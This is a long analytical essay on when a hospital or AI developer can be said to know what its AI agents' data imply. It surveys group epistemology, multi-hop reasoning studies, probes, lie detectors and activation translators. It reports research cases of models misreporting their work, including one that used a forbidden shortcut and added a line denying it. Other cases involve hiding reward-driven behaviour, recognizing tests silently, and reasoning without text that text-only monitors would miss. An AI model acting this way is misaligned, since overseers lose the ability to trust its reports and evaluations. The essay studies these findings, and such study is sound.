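Logicians describe what someone knows by the situations that person cannot rule out. A woman who sees rain through her window can rule out every situation in which the street is dry, but not those in which the rain stops by noon. She knows a fact if it is true in every situation that her information leaves open.

A group can know something in several senses. Suppose the fire exit on a ward is locked. Everyone knows this if each nurse has tried the door, even if each thinks she is the only one who has. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. An announcement at a staff meeting comes close, but an email doesn't, because nobody can be sure who has read it. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses showed that practical computer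 networks cannot, strictly speaking, attain common knowledge.

Distributed knowledge asks much less. A group has it if the fact is true in every situation that all the members' information together leaves open, even if no member knows the fact. In symbols, let Rᵢ be the set of pairs (s, t) such that member i, when in situation s, cannot rule out situation t. Then:

Member i knows φ in s if φ is true in every t with (s, t) in Rᵢ.

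The group has distributed knowledge of φ in s if φ is true in every t with (s, t) in R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so a situation stays open for the group only if no member can rule it out.

In the hospital example, let p be "the patient's kidneys are failing" and q be "this dose is dangerous for her". Agent A has the blood results and knows p. Suppose agent B has the prescription and knows from its training that if her kidneys are failing, the dose is dangerous for her (p → q). Since p and q can each be true or false, there are four possible situations.

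| Kidneys failing (p) | Dose dangerous (q) | Can A rule it out? | Can B rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |

A's information leaves two possible situations, and the dose is dangerous in only one of them. B's information leaves three, and the dose is safe in one of them, so neither agent knows that the dose is dangerous (q). But only the top row is consistent with both agents' information, and the dose is dangerous there, so the two agents have distributed knowledge of the danger.

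### What the collective knowledge instruction assumes

The instruction in the Bank of New England case resembles distributed knowledge because it credited the bank with every employee's piece of the rule, whether or not the employees had spoken to each other. But the instruction only added the pieces together, while the logic of distributed knowledge also assumes that knowers draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. Under that assumption, a child who has learned the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win, because the rules determine the answer. Diamantis's test of effort and obviousness is one way to limit this assumption.

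The definition also assumes that every piece is true. Suppose one agent's summary wrongly lists the patient's kidneys as healthy while another agent has the correct results. If a court pools both as known facts, no possible situation fits both. Because no situations remain, every statement is trivially true in all of them, and the hospital "knows" both that the dose is safe and that it is dangerous. The court would have to decide which records to believe before pooling them.

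Logicians disagree about what distributed knowledge represents. The standard textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi explains it as what a group's members could deduce by pooling what they know. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, call it a misconception that the members could always learn such a fact by talking. For example, agent A might know that "her kidneys are failing and agent B doesn't know it", but this statement becomes false as soon as A tells B, so they can never both know it. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) avoids the problem by defining distributed knowledge as what the members would come to know through full communication, rather than what a "wise man" with access to all their knowledge would know.

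The two definitions agree about the hospital's danger because discussing a dose doesn't change whether it is safe. But both describe something that didn't happen, since no wise man read the hospital's files and the agents did not communicate. Distributed knowledge is a good measure of what a system could have worked out, which is why it helps engineers design networks, but it is not evidence that the system worked it out.

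### What philosophers require of a group

*Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup, 2022) divides philosophers' views on when a group knows something by how far the group's knowledge can differ from its members'.

On the strictest view, a group knows only what enough of its decision-makers know. Kallestrup adds that they must know it as members of that group, and know that the others know it too. Otherwise, if the same seven students made up both a university's library committee and its squash club, the squash club would know that the library was short of textbooks. The law applies a similar limit when it imputes to an organization only what employees learn in the course of their jobs. Nobody at the hospital knew of the danger, so on this view the hospital didn't either.

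Kallestrup rejects the strict view, partly because of an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird. Dr X, a physicist, sets out to show that p, and Dr Y, a mathematician, sets out to prove that p implies q. They have arranged for an assistant to publish a paper concluding that q once both results arrive, and someone has already written the short final step. Both succeed, and the assistant publishes the paper. Neither scientist has heard from the other, so neither knows that they have proved q, but Kallestrup thinks the team knows it.

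Jennifer Lackey objects that the team is only in a position to know q, since information that people could look up differs from information they have looked up. She also asks how a group could act on something that none of its members knows. Kallestrup answers this question well. Each scientist acts on one result by sending it to the assistant, and together these acts get the paper published. His answer to her first objection is weaker. He says the team already believes q because X and Y could easily retrieve it if they corresponded, but neither has yet learned what the other found.

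Bird goes further than Kallestrup. In another of his examples, Dr N publishes a discovery, and everyone who read the paper then dies or forgets it. Years later another scientist finds the paper in an index and uses it. Bird says science knew the result all along, because the paper was there to find. Lackey and Kallestrup disagree. Kallestrup points out that if the library holding the paper burned down, this supposed knowledge would disappear without a change in any scientist.

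In both the hospital and the research team, one agent held p and another held p → q, but the hospital had no assistant to combine them. Its logs held only the facts from which someone could have worked out the danger, so they were even further from knowledge than Dr N's paper, which contained the discovery itself.

A program that compared every prescription with the patient's blood results, and held back the discharge note if they conflicted, could have done the assistant's job. Kallestrup might still not count it, because he excludes non-human stores of information that aren't integrated into human thinking. That seems too strict for a program that can stop a dangerous discharge by itself, since the hospital would be acting on the program's conclusion whether or not anyone read it.

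The more useful requirement is that the group can act on the information as it is actually organized. This requirement draws some support from Kallestrup's principle that someone knows a fact if and only if it is reasonable for them to act as if it were true. Perrier's formula has a similar aim and replaces the logicians' yes-or-no definition with a score.

However, an organization should not be able to avoid knowledge simply by writing rules about what it will consider. Kallestrup imagines a jury that hears strong evidence that a driver is guilty. Each juror has also heard a false report, from a normally reliable source, that the driver was at home, but the judge tells them to ignore this hearsay. Kallestrup concludes that the jury knows the driver is guilty though no individual juror does. Lackey worries that a group could then change what it knows by changing its rules. Kallestrup replies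 that a court can't choose its rules freely because it must follow the law. A hospital has more freedom to choose its rules, but a policy of ignoring automated flags should not make it ignorant of flags that its staff have read.

### Whether one model combines what it has learned

Researchers test whether a model combines facts by asking two-hop questions, which require using one fact to find another. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model must work out who Russ married and then where that person was born. It can write down the spouse's name if it is allowed to write out its reasoning, but if it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps in its activations.

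Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about 693 fictional couples. For 450 of the couples, the training also included answers to two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, so that the models could learn to combine them. The researchers then asked two-hop questions about the other 243 couples. The models had learned the separate facts and did well when they could reason in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without written reasoning.

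A model's layers run in order, so the model has to find the spouse before it can look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tried to help one model by training earlier layers on the marriages and later layers on the birthplaces, but this made no difference. They suspect that learning to produce a name as an answer does not teach a model to use that name to look up something else.

Results improved when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The model could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after it was trained on the fact that a fictional woman's favorite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of her favorite language. It answered about 20 percent of such questions correctly, though it recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones.

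Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for the cause by training small models from scratch on 100,000 fictional biographies. With ordinary training, the models answered about 97 percent of single-fact questions correctly but only 1 or 2 percent of two-hop questions. When the researchers added texts that combined facts about some of the people, accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose as high as 76 percent in the main experiments but stayed at 1 or 2 percent for everyone else. The models had apparently learned connections between particular people instead of a general skill.

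Larger models do better on real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent. Gemini 3 Pro got 34 percent of three-hop questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four hops. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning and had to use a workaround, so Gemini's scores may be slightly less reliable. The results are from January 2026, and the improvement since GPT-4 suggests that newer models would score higher.

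Adding a list of numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46 to 60 percent. The list contained no useful information but gave the model more computation before it had to answer. Whether a model combines two facts can therefore depend on details of the prompt that are unrelated to either fact.

Having both facts in the prompt makes the task much easier for a strong model. When Greenblatt supplied tables of the relevant facts and repeated the question and tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. Small models can still fail. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them short passages stating, for example, that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The models had to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year, choosing from three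 years. Guessing would score 33 percent, and the best models scored about 50 percent. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. These models had not yet been trained to act as assistants, but a patient's record can easily contain more than 500 tokens of unrelated text.

### Conclusions that no document states

Models sometimes combine facts scattered through their training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distances between disguised cities, such as Paris under the name "City 50337", and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. No statement gave a disguised city's real name, and no single distance was enough to identify it. When asked to name the disguised cities, the models were right 56 percent of the time on average.

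In another test, the researchers trained models on individual flips of biased coins. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that does so 80 percent of the time with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell which coin a trained GPT-3.5 model had seen from the probabilities it gave. The models were much less reliable on harder tasks, such as identifying two unnamed mathematical functions whose results were mixed together.

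Treutlein and colleagues tested old models on data designed for the purpose, but their result still means that a developer can't assume its model lacks a conclusion because no training document states it. A patient's lawyer also can't assume that the model has drawn every conclusion its training data support, since Balesni and colleagues found models that failed to combine just two facts. Either side would have to test the model to find out whether it had drawn a particular conclusion.

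The hospital model that wrote the discharge note had an easier task than most of these. Its prompt contained both the dose and the remark about the patient's symptoms, and the danger of such drugs to people with failing kidneys is real and would be mentioned in many training documents. The model could plausibly have made the connection, whereas the agents holding the prescription and the blood results would have had to communicate to make it.

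### Whether groups of agents combine what they hold

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced what researchers now call a hidden profile. The facts that everyone in the group has point to a wrong choice. Other facts, each held by one person, point to the right choice, but only if the group combines them.

Li and colleagues built their tasks on this pattern. They gave three of the tasks to people as well as to GPT-4.1 agents. On those three, discussion raised the agents' score from less than 1 percent to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for agents that had all the facts from the start. Human groups started at 12.5 percent and also finished higher than the agents, but still well below people who had all the facts.

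Longer discussion didn't reliably help the agents, which scored 23.3 percent after 15 rounds but 13.3 percent after 20. Telling them that they might have different information raised the score to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent. Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. It added about 35 percentage points for groups of three and less than one point for groups of seven, though each of the larger group sizes had only five tasks.

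The agents' main weakness was in sharing facts, as the results for two models on 18 tasks show:

| What the agents did | GPT-4.1, percent correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed freely | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Discussed while another agent summarized each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Shared one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option in each of two rounds, then voted | 80.0 | 72.7 |
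| Disclosed everything at the start | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Even when agents disclose their facts, the model that makes the decision may give them the wrong weight. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, gave models lists of facts labelled with the names of the agents who held them. The models gave extra weight to facts labelled with several names, although the repetition confirmed nothing because the researchers had given those agents the same fact. When the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, removing or shuffling the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. A hospital system could make the same mistake if six agents had the same note saying that a patient was well enough to go home and only one had her blood results.

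More facts did not always produce better decisions either. Imel and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on tasks that Li and colleagues had built. The model was right 91 percent of the time with only the private facts, about 70 percent with all the facts and 6 percent with only the shared facts. In natural discussions, a model that read the complete transcript did worse than one that read no notes.

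Agents may also report their conclusions without the facts behind them. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50 percent chance that the order and delivery match, whatever it has seen. A supervisor who receives only these two estimates learns nothing, though the agents' facts together settle the question. In a version with several product features, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing the facts to a final model gave it in all 60.

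Probabilities can sometimes substitute for facts. Chu and Shen also tested three agents, each with a separate reading of whether a machine was working. Because the readings' errors were independent, the right formula recovered the correct overall probability from the agents' estimates alone. The hospital's case is more like the one with the connectors, because neither the prescription nor the blood results alone show whether the dose is safe. If each agent had sent a pharmacist only a risk score, both scores might have been low.

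A model can receive every fact it needs and still answer incorrectly. When Chu and Shen sent a model a compressed table of 1,024 entries, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it needed a larger allowance for reasoning to answer all 25. The model answered all 25 with the smaller allowance when one agent first asked for the entry it needed.

### Several agents as one knower

These experiments give a court little reason to presume that a group of agents knows whatever its members' information implies. The failure rates do not apply directly to hospitals, because Li and colleagues chose tasks on which the shared facts were misleading and agents did badly before discussion, whereas an ordinary prescription and blood test are not misleading. But even in a hospital, an agent that never receives the other agent's fact, or receives only a score, can't use that fact, however capable the agent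 is.

Linke's test leaves open whether the two agents count as one system. In practice, the answer depends more on how the agents are connected than on how many there are. It is reasonable to treat the system as one knower of the two facts if the hospital's engineers put both documents into the context of whichever agent writes the note, or if each agent must send the relevant facts to a final agent that reads them. If the agents merely run on the same servers, they are more like two employees who have never met.

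An expert could rerun the case many times with the same models, prompts and connections to find out whether the system would have recognized the danger. If it warned about the dose in 95 of 100 runs, the system could use the information, and the missing warning would look like a lapse. That would be strong evidence of what the system could do, but would not prove that it had recognized the danger on the day. If it warned only when the expert asked whether the dose was safe, the system was in a position to know, like someone who has to look at his phone to tell the time. If it never warned, nothing in it had put the facts together.

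The expert should not add a connection that the hospital hadn't installed, because that would test a different system, though such a test could still matter for negligence. Human groups also fail to share facts, but managers can't make people disclose everything they know. The hospital could have made its agents share their facts by changing the software, so its failure to do so is harder to excuse, even though the two agents' unshared facts did not amount to actual knowledge.

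## How reliably a model's internal information can be read

An expert can rerun the hospital's assistant to learn what the system was able to work out, but has to read the model's activations to learn what it represented while writing this patient's discharge note. How much those readings prove depends on the tool used to make them.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, as in the simple design from Google DeepMind. To train one for dangerous doses, the developer would go through these steps:

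1. Pharmacists label several thousand discharge notes as dangerous (1) or safe (0), and engineers save the model's activations for each note at one layer.
2. A training program scores each note and compares the score with the label. When a dangerous note scores too low, the program shifts the weights so that similar activations will score higher. When a safe note scores too high, it does the opposite. It repeats this until the scores stop improving.
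3. The engineers train a probe for every other layer in the same way and keep the one that does best on a second set of notes.
4. They measure its errors on a third set, which they have not used before, and choose the score that will set off an alarm.

The usual formula squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the activation, and training sets both the list of weights w and the constant b. For example, a tiny model might have only two numbers in each activation, and a probe trained on it might have w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1.

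Dangerous note, x = (2, 1): w·x + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p = 0.82

Safe note, x = (0.5, 1): w·x + b = 0.75 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.75, so p = 0.32

An alarm set at 0.5 would go off only for the dangerous note. A real probe does the same sum with thousands of numbers. Its score can be badly misleading as a probability if the notes in daily use differ from the training notes. If half of the training notes were dangerous and only one in 10,000 notes in daily use is, a score of 0.82 does not mean an 82 percent chance of danger.

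### Information that is present but not used

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds, because the probe is trained only to predict labels from the model's activations. This training doesn't test whether the information affects what the model does next. A botanist can identify past dry summers from a tree's rings, but that doesn't mean the tree uses this record.

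The probe may produce a conclusion that the model has not reached. Suppose the model represents "this drug leaves the body through the kidneys" and "her kidneys are failing" as two separate patterns and never connects them. A probe that gives each pattern a weight of 1 and sounds an alarm above 1.5 will respond only when both are present. The developer might think it had found the model's conclusion about the dose, when the probe had only added two unconnected facts. The activations would then be no closer to a conclusion than the two documents in the hospital's logs. The developer could test for this by running the probe on notes where both facts are present but the doctor has already reduced the dose. If the alarm still sounds, the probe is probably just adding the two patterns together.

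Researchers learn more by changing a pattern inside the model while it runs and seeing whether the output changes. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When the prompt stated a harmful purpose, its score fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. The researchers then turned down a single pattern linked to refusing requests, and the score rose to 93 percent. So the model could still find the right answers, and the refusal pattern had helped keep them out of its output. The researchers presented this as an early result, like one shared at a lab meeting.

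The hospital's developer could run a similar test. If the model usually warns about dangerous doses but stops when engineers suppress the pattern, those warnings depended on it. If strengthening the pattern makes the missing warning appear in this patient's note, the model had a way to use the information, but the signal may have been too weak. These results would help show whether the model meets the condition in Chopra and White's definition that an agent must be able to use what it knows.

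Interventions can mislead too. Artificially adding a pattern shows what the model can respond to, which may not be what caused its output in the case at issue. A failed intervention proves little, because the engineers may have chosen the wrong layer or missed a second copy of the information.

### Facts that a model recognizes but does not produce

The most careful study of whether models hold facts they don't express begins with a definition. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a question by taking every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and counting how often the correct one gets the higher score:

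K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

The scores can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of it producing each answer, or from a probe on its activations. If the probe's K is clearly higher than that of every output-based method, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

The researchers tested three small open models from Meta, Mistral and Google on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses and the makers, authors or record labels of works and products. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and another model marked the answers. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing its correct answer with a wrong one. Otherwise the labels might have described facts the model had never learned.

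One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the Google model had a 76 percent chance of answering "BMW". Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to give them put the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised that to five, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

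Averaged across the three models, the probe's K was 40 percent higher than that of the best outside method. The gap ranged from 14 percent for Meta's model to 57 percent for Google's. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that a model can contain more information than its answers show, but it is evidence of recognition rather than recall. In those 9 percent of questions, the probe could choose the correct answer only after the researchers had added it to the list. When the probe chose among the answers that the models had actually given, accuracy rose only from 21.2 percent to 23.7 percent. It would have reached 32 percent if the correct answer had always been on the list.

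A probe that ranks answers perfectly can still make a poor alarm. The probe gave "Volvo Buses", the best answer, a score of only 0.465, so an alarm set at 0.5 would have rejected all six answers, including both correct ones. Basu and colleagues' figure of 98.2 percent for clinical hazards also measures ranking, not how many hazards a working alarm would catch.

### Lie detectors that follow something else

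Some researchers have tried to read whether a model represents a statement as true, which would be more useful to a court than a probe for one kind of danger. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that does not need statements labelled true or false. It searches the model's activations for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation consistent scores, so if "the drug is safe" scores 0.9, "the drug is not safe" should score about 0.1. But the method might instead find a pattern that tracks what a character in the text believes, because that also reverses when a statement is negated. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann were among the early critics of such detectors.

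Later researchers returned to labelled examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built probes for deceptive behavior in general, including deception that involves no outright lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes, including these, on models playing characters who reject established facts. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered each question truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in character, producing 8,916 answers.

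A probe could do well on this test by detecting that the model was playing a character. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on true and false answers given under the same character's instructions, and many of the probes failed. To find out what the probes were detecting instead of truth, they built three more tests in which a probe that detected truth and one that detected a likely substitute would give opposite results.

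| What a probe might mistake for truth | How the test separates the two |
|---|---|
| The answer the model is likely to give | Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes more likely |
| What the current character believes | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
| Obedience to instructions | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]" |

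All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. They may still be useful, but a probe's high score on data its makers chose is weak evidence that it detects deception. A probe for dangerous doses could go wrong in the same way. If most of the notes with dangerous doses in its training set came from intensive care, it might learn to recognize intensive care rather than dangerous doses.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the true answer broke an instruction. The probe passed all three tests and did best overall. Better training data therefore helps, but the probe may still rely on substitutes for truth that the researchers did not think to test. Other work they cite found that a model's representation of truth depends on context and can change greatly during a conversation, so a probe that works on short questions may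 fail on a long patient record.

Their definition of lying also differs from a court's. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is openly playing a part, because the user receives the same falsehood either way. A court would not usually treat an actor's lines as lies. The difference matters in cases like Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that its targets were simulated. A probe that tracks whatever the model is currently treating as true might not flag those statements as false, while one that tracks its ordinary beliefs might.

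### Turning activations into words

A probe answers only the question that its makers trained it on. The translator that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic has no such question. Its two parts, one that describes an activation and one that rebuilds it from the description, both started as copies of the model under study. The researchers first trained them on summaries of ordinary text, because without this step the descriptions were nonsense, and then rewarded accurate rebuilding. They measure success as

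1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect translator would score 1. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so part of what the activation contains is still missing from the description.

The descriptions helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the question gave any plausible hint of it. That led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Probably no one would have thought to train a probe for this beforehand.

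In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model wrote the answer, and another method showed that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The timing might matter to a court, since planning is stronger evidence of intent.

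The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what a model did. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned the edited text back into an activation and used the difference to adjust the model. This made it give odd numbers more often than a random adjustment did, so the description had captured something that influenced the answer. A similar edit, meant to make the model rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", worked only about half the time.

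The main weakness is that the translator makes things up. For example, descriptions of a text about Korean history named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighboring words were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check these claims only against the text the model had read, and nobody can check a description of what the model believed in the same way.

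### Signs that a model recognizes a test

Developers test models in invented situations, and the results mean less if a model behaves well only because it has recognized the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this recognition in Opus 4.6 by translating its activations at 50 random points in each response into descriptions. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

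By this measure, test awareness exceeded 5 percent on ten of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations. During the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the tool also found signs of unspoken reasoning about a grader, in a case where the model had used a forbidden shortcut in a program and added a line declaring that it had not.

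Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the model's activations toward a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them in the opposite direction. When they rewrote test questions to seem more realistic, it fell or stayed the same. These checks make the general finding believable, but they don't show how sure the model was in any one case. The researchers warn that a rate of 20 percent does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time.

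The tool missed some signs of awareness and gave some false alarms. In one test, which gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, partly because 50 points cover little of a long response. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, but both were conversations about designing tests in which the model did not suspect that it was being tested.

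Reading activations has an advantage over asking the model afterwards. A question can lead the model to put clues together for the first time, which is the problem with asking it whether the hospital patient's dose was safe. The translator receives only a single activation, not the whole conversation, so it has less to reason from. The researchers speculate that this makes its descriptions closer to what the model represented at the time.

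### What one alarm is worth

Even a very accurate probe gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a developer handles 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of them dangerous, and its probe catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The probe would then flag 99 dangerous conversations and 9,999 harmless ones.

True alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99

False alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

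Share of alarms that are right = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1 percent

If nobody reads an alarm, no person learns anything from it. Reading one may not be enough for knowledge either. An employee who understands these figures and opens a single alarm learns that the chance of danger is about 1 in 100, far below the high probability that can count as knowledge under the Model Penal Code.

A colleague who misunderstands the figures might think that an alarm from a probe with 99 percent accuracy has a 99 percent chance of being correct. If the alarm was correct, his belief that there was danger would be true, though he held it for a bad reason. Diamantis says that criminal law doesn't require the belief to be justified, so he might have known of the danger even if his better-informed colleague did not.

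The better-informed employee still can't safely ignore the alarm, because a flagged conversation is about 98 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. If someone could die and a pharmacist can check the dose in five minutes, doing nothing could well be reckless. But checking all 10,098 alarms would take about 840 hours, so the developer would want to shorten the list first. The table shows how much a second or third automated check could help if it had the same error rates as the first.

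| Checks that flagged the conversation | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1 percent |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 98 | 100 | 49.5 percent |
| Three, with unrelated errors | 97 | 1 | 99 percent |
| Two, if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | 1.9 percent |

Two checks with unrelated errors would leave the pharmacist about 16 hours of work and miss only about one more dangerous case. But two probes that read the same activations and learned from the same notes will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would add little. A different kind of evidence, such as blood results, is better than a second probe. Once the pharmacist has compared the prescription with the blood results and seen the danger, she has actual knowledge of it, and the court no longer needs to decide how much weight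 to give the probe's score.

The complaint against OpenAI over Adam Raine's death refers to 23 messages that software flagged with more than 90 percent confidence. To interpret these scores, a court would need to know how often messages with similar scores in real conversations turned out to be about self-harm. Many flags on one person's messages are stronger evidence than one flag, but weaker than the same number of unrelated warnings, because the same error in interpreting that person's writing could cause them all.

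A developer that has measured its probe's errors and checked a good sample of alarms may know that about 100 conversations in every million are dangerous, without knowing which ones. The developer then knows of a risk in the product but doesn't know of the danger to this patient. The same is true of a researcher who finds that the model often leaves out warnings.

### How far developers trust these tools

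Translating activations is unreliable and also takes a lot of computation. The translator generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Anthropic said in May 2026 that this made it impractical to run the tool on every token of a long transcript or to use it for large-scale monitoring during training.

By December, Lindsey reported that tools for putting internal activity into words were forming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic's interpretability team had also turned from trying to explain models completely to safety work that might produce results within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

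One reason for the hurry is Lindsey's concern about monitors that read only text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The tools for reading activations are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that their new method of reading middle layers identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, mainly because it discards noisy data.

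Much of the published evidence comes from conditions easier than those in a hospital. Orgad and colleagues point out that many interpretability studies use small models and simplified tasks, often predicting a single next token, and don't thoroughly compare their methods with alternatives. A court should want results obtained with the model and the kind of text at issue in the case.

Lindsey's assessment is a fair reason not to treat one reading as proof of what a model represented, let alone of what its developer knew. It is a poor reason to ignore the readings altogether, because even a method that often raises false alarms can give good reason to investigate.

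### Knowing what to look for afterwards

After the patient is harmed, an investigator knows that the problem was a certain drug, at a certain dose, in someone with failing kidneys. She can build a probe for that combination, run the note through the model again and find the pattern. Before any harm, a developer has to judge which of thousands of possible mistakes deserve a probe. So even if a probe built afterwards shows that the information was in the model, it can't show that the developer would have found it.

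The same reading also looks more convincing in hindsight. With one dangerous conversation in 10,000, an alarm from the probe in the example means about a 1 percent chance of danger. An investigator who already thinks it as likely as not that a conversation was dangerous would calculate

0.99 × 0.5 / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 99 percent

Both calculations are correct. But jurors who hear only the investigator's figure might think that the developer had ignored a near certainty.

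An investigator who runs many probes can also find patterns that mean nothing. Suppose she runs 100 probes on a harmless note, each for a different kind of guilty knowledge and each with a 1 percent false alarm rate. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

Translators reduce this problem because nobody has to choose the question in advance, but someone still has to decide which descriptions matter. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model did odd things, such as putting chocolate in recipes, because it had learned that a flawed grading system would reward them. Without access to the training data, agents with the translator found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, according to Anthropic, compared with less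 than 3 percent for agents with other tools. So even agents looking for something hidden usually failed to find it. The results also depended on the layer, as a translator trained on a later one revealed some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive behind them.

Investigations of this kind are becoming more common. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has put significant effort into working out what models were "thinking" in recent incidents. An investigator in the hospital's case could guard against hindsight by writing down what she will count as a sign of danger before she opens the patient's note. She could then mix the note with a few hundred from similar patients who came to no harm, and have someone judge the readings without knowing which note is which. To find out what the developer could have seen at the time, she should use the probe the developer had then, with the alarm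 threshold its engineers had set.

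## Whether imputing knowledge makes companies look harder or look away

Whether a developer runs a probe may depend on how courts treat the readings. If courts hold that a company knows only what its people have found out, it can protect itself by not looking. If they hold that it knows everything in its systems, ignorance no longer protects it, but it may be liable whatever it does and so gain little by searching.

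### Why a company might prefer not to know

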